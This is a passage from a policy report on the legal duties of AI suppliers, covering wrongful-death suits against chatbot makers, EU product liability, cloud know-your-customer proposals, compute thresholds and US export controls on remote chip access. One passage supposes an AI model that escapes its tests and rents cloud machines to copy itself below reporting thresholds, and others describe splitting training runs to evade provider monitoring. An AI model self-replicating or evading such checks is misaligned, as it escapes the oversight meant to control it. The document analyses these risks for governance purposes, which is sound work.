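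This case will not now resolve the question, because the parties agreed to settle. ABC17 News reported that a court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed a settlement that included Google, and that the defendants had also settled four other cases. It could not learn the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, still listed the suit as active on 18 February, before the 90 days had run out. No jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the earlier order, so other judges do not have to follow it.

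### What Microsoft is accused of

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. For months ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft that December. The suit was the first wrongful-death case over a chatbot to target Microsoft, according to Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*.

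The estate alleges that in 2024 Microsoft let OpenAI release a riskier ChatGPT model, even though it knew OpenAI had cut the safety tests short. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft Sued Over Mother's Murder By Son*, adds that the suit concerns Microsoft as an equity holder in OpenAI. Neither allegation is about renting out computers, so if Microsoft helped decide when the product was safe to release, it would face the same claim even if it had never owned a data centre.

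No court appears to have ruled on whether the claim against Microsoft is sound. In February 2026 a judge joined the suit to 11 others against OpenAI, over the estate's objection, and paused any challenge to the pleadings until a coordinating judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists all twelve suits). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

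Other plaintiffs have not sued suppliers. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June over the death of a Canadian woman's daughter, describes OpenAI's operations as "powered by Microsoft Corporation" but appears to name only OpenAI and Altman as defendants. In November four advocacy groups sued over AI agents that had broken into other people's systems. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, all as developers. The groups want court orders rather than money, so they had less reason to look for a richer defendant.

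### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product, but the new one expressly includes it and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

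Under the directive, a component can be tangible or intangible, and it can also be a "related service". This is a digital service, integrated into or connected to a product, without which the product could not perform one of its functions. One example in the preamble is traffic data streamed to a navigation system. If a defective component makes the product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's manufacturer, provided that the manufacturer supplied the component or agreed to its inclusion.

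Compute that runs a released model seems to fit this definition, because a chatbot can't answer without it. The preamble excludes internet access, which connected products also need, because manufacturers don't control it. A cloud provider would have a weak claim to the same exemption, since developers choose and configure their cloud services. Its better defence is that a component's supplier is liable only if the component itself is defective, and a machine that correctly runs a harmful model is working as it should. The provider could be liable if a fault in its service garbled the model's answers or shut down a patient monitor.

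Training compute is further removed because it helps to make the model, as a press helps to make a car door, but never reaches the user. Chips are clearly products, but they raise the same question about defects. According to the preamble, information is not a product, though the definition of a component is broad enough that someone could argue it covers labelled data. A component maker also has a defence if the fault lay in the finished product's design or in the manufacturer's instructions, and a labelling firm that followed a developer's labelling instructions would surely use it.

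Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, and some losses of property and data. A company such as Hugging Face would have to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based AI claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act covers suppliers to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies AI systems, tools, services, components or processes for its system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

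A cloud provider that hosts the hiring software is probably covered. But a frontier developer is usually a supplier itself, selling a general-purpose model to the company that builds the software. The developer's own chip makers and labelling firms are then suppliers to a supplier, so they are not covered unless the developer builds a high-risk system itself. Article 25 also gives injured people no right to compensation. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, and the EU has moved to postpone most of them to December 2027 or later.

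### Should suppliers pay more often?

People tend to sue suppliers when the company that hurt them can't pay. In the 1980s a small American firm, Vitek, sold jaw implants containing Teflon, which broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had sold it a few cents' worth of Teflon per implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, largely because it had supplied a sound material and had no part in the design. But DuPont spent millions on lawyers, and it and other companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In 1998 Congress passed a law to shield such suppliers.

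Supporters of supplier liability can point out that the patients needed a defendant with money, and opponents can reply that the suits drove suppliers away from a useful trade. The opponents' point probably applies less to AI, because implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, while frontier developers are among the biggest customers of Nvidia and the cloud providers. Those suppliers would be more likely to raise prices and ask questions than to leave. Anyone who thinks AI development is too fast might welcome some reduction in supply anyway.

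How much a supplier's money would help depends on the size of the disaster. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so the threat of damages can't deter it beyond that amount. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its cloud provider $3 trillion:

| Harm | Developer alone could pay | Developer and provider could pay |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $3 trillion | 33% | 100% |
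| $10 quadrillion (a billion deaths at $10 million each) | 0.01% | 0.04% |

Supplier liability adds most in the middle row, where the harm would ruin the developer but not its supplier. It does almost nothing for the catastrophes in the bottom row. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) separates compensation after a harm from steps that prevent it, and only prevention helps against a catastrophe.

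Liability might still encourage prevention, because a cloud provider that expected to pay part of the damages would have a reason to monitor its customers and charge reckless ones more. A chip maker can monitor much less once it has delivered the chips. Hopkins and colleagues note that nobody can reliably trace a model's output to one source of data, so a victim would struggle to prove which supplier's data caused the harm.

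Liability could also discourage suppliers from finding out what their customers do. In Garcia's case, Google's own safety research became evidence against it. A lawyer who read Conway's order might advise a cloud provider to offer every customer the same service and to commission no research on how they use it. Strict liability would remove that incentive, since ignorance would be no defence, but it would also make suppliers liable for risks they can't control. A legislature could instead protect suppliers that make reasonable checks and act on what they find.

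Nuclear law mostly exempts suppliers from liability. International conventions hold only the plant's operator liable and require it to carry insurance. India departed from this in 2010 by letting operators recover money from suppliers. Western reactor makers then held back from building there, although Russia's Rosatom continued, and India's parliament dropped the provision in December 2025. The nuclear model makes the party in control responsible, but it depends on insurance and licensing that frontier developers don't have.

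The best-known liability bills in Congress also focus on the companies closest to the harm. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product-liability claim against the developers and deployers of AI systems. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced that June, would shield developers from some suits over errors made when professionals use their models, if the developers disclose enough about how the models work. As introduced, neither bill sets rules specifically for chip makers, cloud providers or labelling firms, so judges would still have to decide how far the component-parts rule and negligence law apply to those suppliers.

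## What would know-your-customer rules require of cloud providers?

If plaintiffs can use a supplier's knowledge against it, the supplier has a reason not to ask its customers questions. Banks had a similar reason until governments required them to ask. Bankers call this duty know-your-customer, or KYC, and US officials have been trying to extend it to cloud providers since 2021.

### What banks do, and what it achieves

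American banks owe the duty mainly under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the PATRIOT Act of 2001. When a company opens an account, the bank has to:

1. identify the company and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it;
2. assess the risk that it will launder money or finance terrorism, and investigate further if the risk is high;
3. monitor the account and keep records;
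4. report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an industry estimate that financial companies spent $274.1 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the US. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, had a budget of only $229 million for 2024, so the companies pay for nearly all of this work.

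How much crime KYC prevents is much less clear. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. That figure leaves out crimes that bank monitoring deterred, which nobody can count, but it is not a strong argument for copying the scheme.

The early history of bank reporting is also discouraging. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty, but so did evasion. Because banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. A cloud scheme with a public threshold would give customers the same reason to split up their computing.

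### Egan and Heim's proposal

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a version of KYC for companies that rent out enough compute to train a frontier model. In 2023 that meant a few companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia. (BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, separates this from another idea, that developers should check the people who use their models.)

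The duty would apply once the total number of operations a customer's chips perform reaches a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of the time. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so few customers would reach the threshold, and those that did could afford the paperwork. The government would lower the threshold if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute, and could raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

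Most customers large enough to reach the threshold state how much computing power they want when they sign the contract. For the rest, the provider would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut off the customer's access.

The provider would record much of the same information as a bank, including proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identity and nationality of beneficial owners. It would check these details against government registries. It would also ask in general terms what the compute was for and whether the customer would sublet any of it, and then watch for use that didn't match the answers. For example, a company would have to explain the mismatch if it said it was serving a finished model to users but its usage looked like training a new one.

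Providers would not report every customer above the threshold, only those that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The suggested warning signs include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology;
- strong ties to a country of concern;
- money from an unclear source;
- a request for much more compute than the leading models of the day had needed.

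The last of these is a sign of ambition more than bad character. OpenAI or Anthropic could trigger it with each big new model, so the scheme would produce reports on well-known companies as well as suspicious unknown customers.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would set the threshold, write the profiles and make spot checks. It could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules, fine providers that didn't comply, and perhaps pay whistleblowers. Egan and Heim also wanted an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets KYC standards for banks, because customers could otherwise avoid the American rules by renting machines in other countries.

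### What a provider can tell from its own records

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a longer paper by Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), describes four roles for cloud providers. As securers, they protect models from theft. As record keepers, they record who used how much compute, and investigators could consult those records after an accident. As verifiers, they check what customers tell them or the government. As enforcers, they slow, suspend or refuse service to customers that break the rules.

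Providers already perform the first two roles to some extent, though the researchers doubt that existing security would stop hackers working for a government. Verification and enforcement would be a bigger change. But a provider that thinks it owes the public something can begin before Congress passes a law, by writing safety conditions into its terms of service and suspending customers that breach them.

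Cloud providers already have much of the information they would need. Besides recording the chips and hours it bills for, a provider usually measures the machines' power use and the traffic between them to keep them running. A large training run is recognisable in these measurements because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with one another in regular ways and send little to the outside internet. By contrast, a model serving the public has to answer outside requests all day.

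Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one test on data from an MIT computing centre, it was 95 percent accurate at telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues are cautious about this result. The researchers who collect such data mostly run the workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than a commercial data centre's, and a provider that checked 1,000 workloads with 95 percent accuracy would misjudge about 50. Since 2024, developers have also put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so part of a training run looks like ordinary use of a finished model.

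None of this would show a provider what data went into a model or whether anyone had tested it for safety. Providers could find out by reading customers' code, but Heim and colleagues consider that unacceptable. They hope instead for "confidential computing", in which a sealed part of the chip certifies one fact, such as that a particular test ran, and reveals nothing else. When they wrote, nobody had fully proved the technique in commercial use.

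### Counting a training run

Several US rules and bills set their threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the run uses 40 percent of that capacity. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so one chip does

0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day.

Dividing 10<sup>26</sup> by this number gives about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. (Heim and colleagues' example, 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization, comes to about 1.6 times the threshold.) At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the rental would cost about $139 million, a sale no provider would overlook.

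A cloud provider might overlook a training run if it hosts only part of it. A developer can train half the model with one provider and finish with another, or use several at the same time.

| How the developer divides the run | What each provider sees | Operations each provider counts | Peak operations per second at each provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100,000 chips for 29 days | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |
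| Two providers, one after the other | 100,000 chips for 14.5 days | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Ten providers at once | 10,000 chips for 29 days | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> |

A rule based only on the total would miss both kinds of splitting. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track the rate as well. This would catch the developer that moves from one provider to another, because each provider would see 100,000 chips running. It probably wouldn't catch the developer that uses ten providers at once, since many ordinary AI companies rent 10,000 chips.

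A developer can hide a training run that only just reaches the threshold by splitting it between two providers. Heim and colleagues argue that splitting is impractical because it would take more than ten, but that is true only of a run ten times the threshold, the size they expected for the next generation of models. Their stronger argument is that splitting a run across providers simultaneously is slow and awkward, because the chips have to keep exchanging results and the links between different companies' data centres are poor.

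Providers could catch more evasion if they shared information about their customers. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Antitrust law limits what competitors may share, although US regulators have said that well-designed sharing about cyber threats is unlikely to be a problem, and Egan and Heim wanted similar guidance for compute. But matching lists doesn't help if a customer uses a different shell company with each provider. Egan and Heim hoped that a new requirement for US companies to report their owners to FinCEN would make this harder, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

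### The unfinished US rules

President Trump signed the first order on cloud customers on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. It directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and was not specifically about AI. The order came after the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks. Foreign hackers often rent American servers, use them briefly and move on before investigators can identify them.

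President Biden's AI order of October 2023 extended the rules to AI. Providers were to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The interim threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The order also required owners of computing clusters faster than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, to tell the government where the clusters were. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would have been exempt from this requirement, and could have completed a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 48 days.

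Commerce tried to carry out both orders in one proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Every US provider would have had to run a programme to identify its foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and make its foreign resellers do the same. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), a report on a training run would have covered its expected size and dates, the model, and the customer's security practices and past breaches. The government could have made a provider close the accounts of malicious hackers.

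A provider would have had to report a transaction only if it had "knowledge" of it. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness that the transaction was highly probable, and that officials could infer this awareness from wilful blindness, much as courts do with accomplices.

Industry groups criticized the proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called KYC costly, hard on small businesses and "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS at scale", and asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. The i2Coalition, a trade group for infrastructure companies, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on what customers certified about their own models. This would make compliance easier for honest customers, but it would also make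 evasion easier for dishonest ones. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) offered more useful criticism. Its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* advised Commerce to proceed with only identity checks for now and to explain more clearly what it wanted to achieve by monitoring AI.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting training runs. Trump's own 2021 order survived, so Commerce could still finish the rule on identity checks, but it appears not to have done so. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

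California came close to a broader duty. Its bill SB 1047 would have covered anyone operating a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill (one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million), the operator would have had to:

- establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the compute for;
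- assess whether it intended to train such a model;
- log the internet addresses used to reach the machines;
- keep its records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was training or running there.

These duties applied to American customers as well as foreign ones. The requirement to be able to stop a run went further than anything in the federal proposal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of how they were used. SB 53, which he signed a year later, puts no such duties on cluster operators.

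A draft federal law proposed in 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar would make cloud providers verify their foreign customers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026; Axios, *Gottheimer and Moolenaar roll out AI cloud security bill*, 26 June 2026). Providers would also have to notify the intelligence agencies about any foreign customer associated with a "specified foreign entity", a term from the tax code that mainly covers organisations tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules.

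Although the bill's title is about training AI models, its operative clauses never mention training. They contain no compute threshold, and they would bar a customer only for malicious cyber activity. The government would notice a Chinese company that quietly trained a frontier model because it was Chinese, but would not notice an American company that did the same. Export law has gone further on China. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

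### Whom would the checks find?

OpenAI's cloud providers already know who it is, so know-your-customer rules would not uncover it. Egan and Heim point out that orders on this scale usually go through a sales team, which may already check that the customer can pay. The government also knows who the big developers are. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that invites them to submit models for testing before release, and a Senate bill that would require them to register their models. Verifying the identities of OpenAI's directors would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

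For known developers, the useful part of KYC is an independent count of the compute they use. A provider's bills could help show whether a developer had told the truth about reaching SB 53's threshold, but they would not be conclusive. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model takes two to four times as much compute as the final training run, so a bill for 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could mean a final run of 10<sup>26</sup> or half that.

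Egan and Heim's scheme would also cover the cloud provider whose customer skipped its safety tests and asked for one training run to be billed as two smaller projects. The provider would have had to count the two projects together, and if it didn't, it would have breached its own duty, whatever the customer went on to do.

Identity checks are most useful against unknown developers. There can't be many of these at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because a training run that size costs $139 million, and a customer who can raise that much in secret, such as a front for a foreign government, can also afford convincing paperwork. At 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the same calculation gives 1,000 chips for 29 days, or about $1.4 million, which thousands of companies could afford. A threshold at that level would identify far more unknown developers, but it would also cover universities and start-ups that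 pose no special danger, and compliance costs would begin to resemble those of banks. As training becomes more efficient and dangerous abilities need less compute, governments will have more reason to accept those costs.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim mention another possible customer, an AI model that spreads like a computer worm and rents machines to copy itself. Such a model seemed far-fetched in 2023, but less so after models escaped from their tests in 2026. Checks could ensure that every account belongs to a real person or company. But a model that only ran copies of itself would stay far below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. To stop it, providers would have to verify small accounts too, including American ones, and businesses complained most about broad rules of this kind.

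### Privacy, and providers that aren't independent

Customers might reasonably object to a cloud provider reporting on them. Egan and Heim answer that their scheme uses information the provider needs for billing anyway and doesn't require it to look at code or data. Heim and colleagues add that the scheme would affect a small number of large companies, whereas privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals. These are good answers for the narrow scheme but weaker ones for the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign customer, however small.

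It also does little for foreign companies that worry about the US government. Allison and Triolo report that French experts warned President Emmanuel Macron about the risk to trade secrets and thought the rules could strengthen American dominance. They suggest that each developer report to its own government, and that governments then share what they agree to share. American providers would only confirm that the developer had notified someone.

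US law might currently prevent a cloud provider from reporting a suspicious customer to the government. Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* notes that companies generally may not disclose customers' content or records to the government. The law makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, but a large training run with an evasive owner would rarely qualify. A provider can therefore question customers and refuse service on its own initiative, but routine reporting probably needs legislation.

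Data centres owned by AI developers are a bigger gap. Google and Meta train models on their own machines, so identity checks would be pointless because the provider and the customer are the same company. Both papers propose including such companies, and Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes, prudential rules like those for banks, and direct inspections. Those measures might work, but they would regulate the developer itself rather than place a duty on an outside supplier.

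Even a provider that is a separate company may have invested in its customer, as Amazon has in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, since both gain from rapid progress. They propose extra outside scrutiny, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and possibly antitrust limits on the closest partnerships. The history of know-your-customer rules in banking suggests that the scrutiny would need to be backed by large fines.

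KYC rules couldLead a customer to reveal sensitive plans to a provider that competes with it. Google rents machines to Anthropic, and if a KYC form required the size, timing and purpose of Anthropic's next training run, Google would learn what a rival would like to know. Heim and colleagues point to industries that restrict how the owner of a platform may compete on it. They also discuss letting customers prove facts about their work directly to a regulator. If developers sent their sensitive answers to the regulator, Google would learn no more than it already knew from billing, but could still switch off the machines if the regulator asked.

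## What do export controls demand of chip makers and data-centre operators?

Export controls already require suppliers to find out about their customers, whereas know-your-customer rules for cloud providers are mostly still proposals. The government fines suppliers that sell to prohibited customers. The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods that also have military uses. BIS first restricted advanced AI chips for China in October 2022. Since November 2026 it has also restricted chips for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

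### When an exporter needs a licence

Most American goods go abroad without a licence. Four things can make one necessary:

- The item. BIS gives sensitive goods a classification number. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, and servers built around them are 4A090.
- The destination. Those chips need a licence for China but generally not for Germany.
- The end user. A company on the Entity List may need a licence for goods that its neighbours can buy freely.
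- The end use. An exporter needs a licence for almost anything it knows the buyer will use to make chemical or biological weapons, in any country.

The controls still apply after the first sale. A buyer that sends a chip on to a third country, or passes it to a new user in the same foreign country, may need a licence too. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they can apply to an Nvidia chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan even if it never enters the United States.

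End-use controls generally apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the use. As in the proposed cloud rule, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

A red flag is a fact about a transaction that obliges the exporter to inquire before going ahead. BIS publishes examples, such as a customer that is reluctant to say what the goods are for, orders something that doesn't fit its business, or turns down the installation and training that buyers usually want. In 2025 BIS added examples for AI chips, such as a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling to run what it has ordered. If there are no red flags, the exporter can usually take the customer's word. If there is one and the exporter's inquiries don't explain it, the exporter should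 drop the sale or take the matter to BIS.

The government does not have to prove intent to impose a civil penalty. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), so a company can be fined because a clerk misread a list. The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher, according to Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026). For a billion-dollar chip order, the maximum would be $2 billion. Criminal penalties, which require a wilful violation, go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which would probably hurt a chip maker more than any fine.

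But where knowledge is part of the control, as it is for most end uses, an exporter that had no knowledge has not broken the rule. Only some parts of the November rule depend on knowledge.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Chinese companies and their overseas subsidiaries could not freely buy the best American chips, as Liu (2026) points out in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, but they could rent them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. A company in Shanghai could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia as long as somebody else owned them.

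BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. BIS announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual. It is an "interim final" rule, meaning that it took effect before the public could comment, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier texts used "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order changed the name. The new term refers to the same chips and models as before, and no part of the rule requires a machine to be more intelligent than people.

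Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips or servers if they know the goods will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Group D:5). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, lists China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan among the group's more than 20 members. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and whether it provides the compute directly or through a reseller. BIS will decide each application on its merits.

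"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power used in US export rules. For one chip, TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* gives that chip's speed as 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. So:

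TPP of one B300 = 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

12,000,000 / 60,000 = 200 chips

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, so three racks exceed the limit. The older H100 scores about 15,800, so its limit is roughly 760 chips.

This is a very low threshold for a rule about advanced models. At the speed assumed earlier for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to finish. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, concludes that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre. BIS responds that it also wants to stop companies running powerful models, which takes fewer chips than training them. And because TPP measures capacity, a customer can't stay under the limit by renting a huge cluster for only a week.

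An operator also cannot avoid the rule by spreading one customer over several connected sites. Suppose it gives a Chinese company 150 B300s in Singapore and 100 across the border in Johor. Each site is below the limit, but together they provide 15,000,000 TPP. If the operator has connected the sites so that they share work and copy data as one system, they are "linked data centres" and their totals count together. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve listed-country customers from the rest. The outcome is less clear if the customer rents from two unrelated operators, each below the limit.

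The duty can also arise long after delivery. If a Malaysian operator imported its chips for a German car maker and later rents them to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, the change of use can require a licence. The operator needs that licence even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made system doesn't remove the duty either, because the exemption from the EAR for many foreign products with only a small share of American parts doesn't apply here.

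Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one risk "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements open to challenge, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions give operators a reasonable argument that they broke no rules.

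BIS makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next, because it says they don't pose the same security threat. An operator may find the exception hard to apply, because recommenders can run on the same chips as other models and the customer can quickly change what it runs. An operator that relied on the exception would have to keep checking, or trust the customer to report changes.

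A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely than most to pass the chips on. An earlier version also included Norway and South Africa, according to the Korean journalist 황 (2026), in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*. This requirement depends on the destination, so an exporter can break it without knowing anything about the final user. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can receive chips there without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

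The rule also tightens the duties of chip factories. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had already required them to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless they could show otherwise. That earlier rule followed the discovery that chips TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, matched one inside a Huawei AI processor. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer or its parent company is in a country for which a licence is required.

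Finally, the rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Biden administration wrote in its last days and the government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere, capped the number most countries could buy, and controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Without it, the EAR has no classification specifically for model weights.

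### How companies responded

Bitdeer, a cloud provider, began blocking internet addresses in D:5 countries from its AI service and strengthened its checks on every customer, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules*. The customer checks matter more than the blocking, because the licence duty depends on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, while an internet address shows only roughly where a user is. The blocking would let in a ByteDance engineer in Singapore and shut out a French employee visiting Shanghai.

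The rule has also affected lending. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The largest was $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres, whose sites in Malaysia serve ByteDance. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause making the borrower responsible for complying with US export law, and a breach could allow them to declare a default. Bloomberg had found no cancelled deals by then. Within a week of the rule taking effect, banks were asking data centres who rented their machines. Faisal also reports that the rule presumes knowledge if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose its owners, which would explain why lenders want documentation.

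US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson puts its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. The allegations remain unproven. If they are true, investigators will want to know what Nvidia's sales staff saw and whether anyone asked about it.

### Three enforcement cases

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes software for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold about $45 million of hardware and software to the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. BIS had listed the university in 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers supported work on nuclear explosions. The sales used another name for the university, Central South CAD Center. Soon after the listing, the head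 of sales in China told colleagues to use that name in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive.

A customer that changes its English name just after a listing is almost by definition a red flag. Cadence's local staff ignored it and kept what they knew from the company's compliance team, but Cadence still paid a penalty. Export law handles the problem of many hands better than moral argument does here, because a company can't usually excuse itself by saying that its lawyers didn't know what its salespeople knew.

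Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for sending equipment to SMIC, China's largest chip maker, without the licence that SMIC's place on the Entity List required. The equipment went first to the company's South Korean subsidiary for assembly, but it still needed a licence because the controls apply to the goods even when they pass through another country. The penalty was the legal maximum, about twice the value of the shipments.

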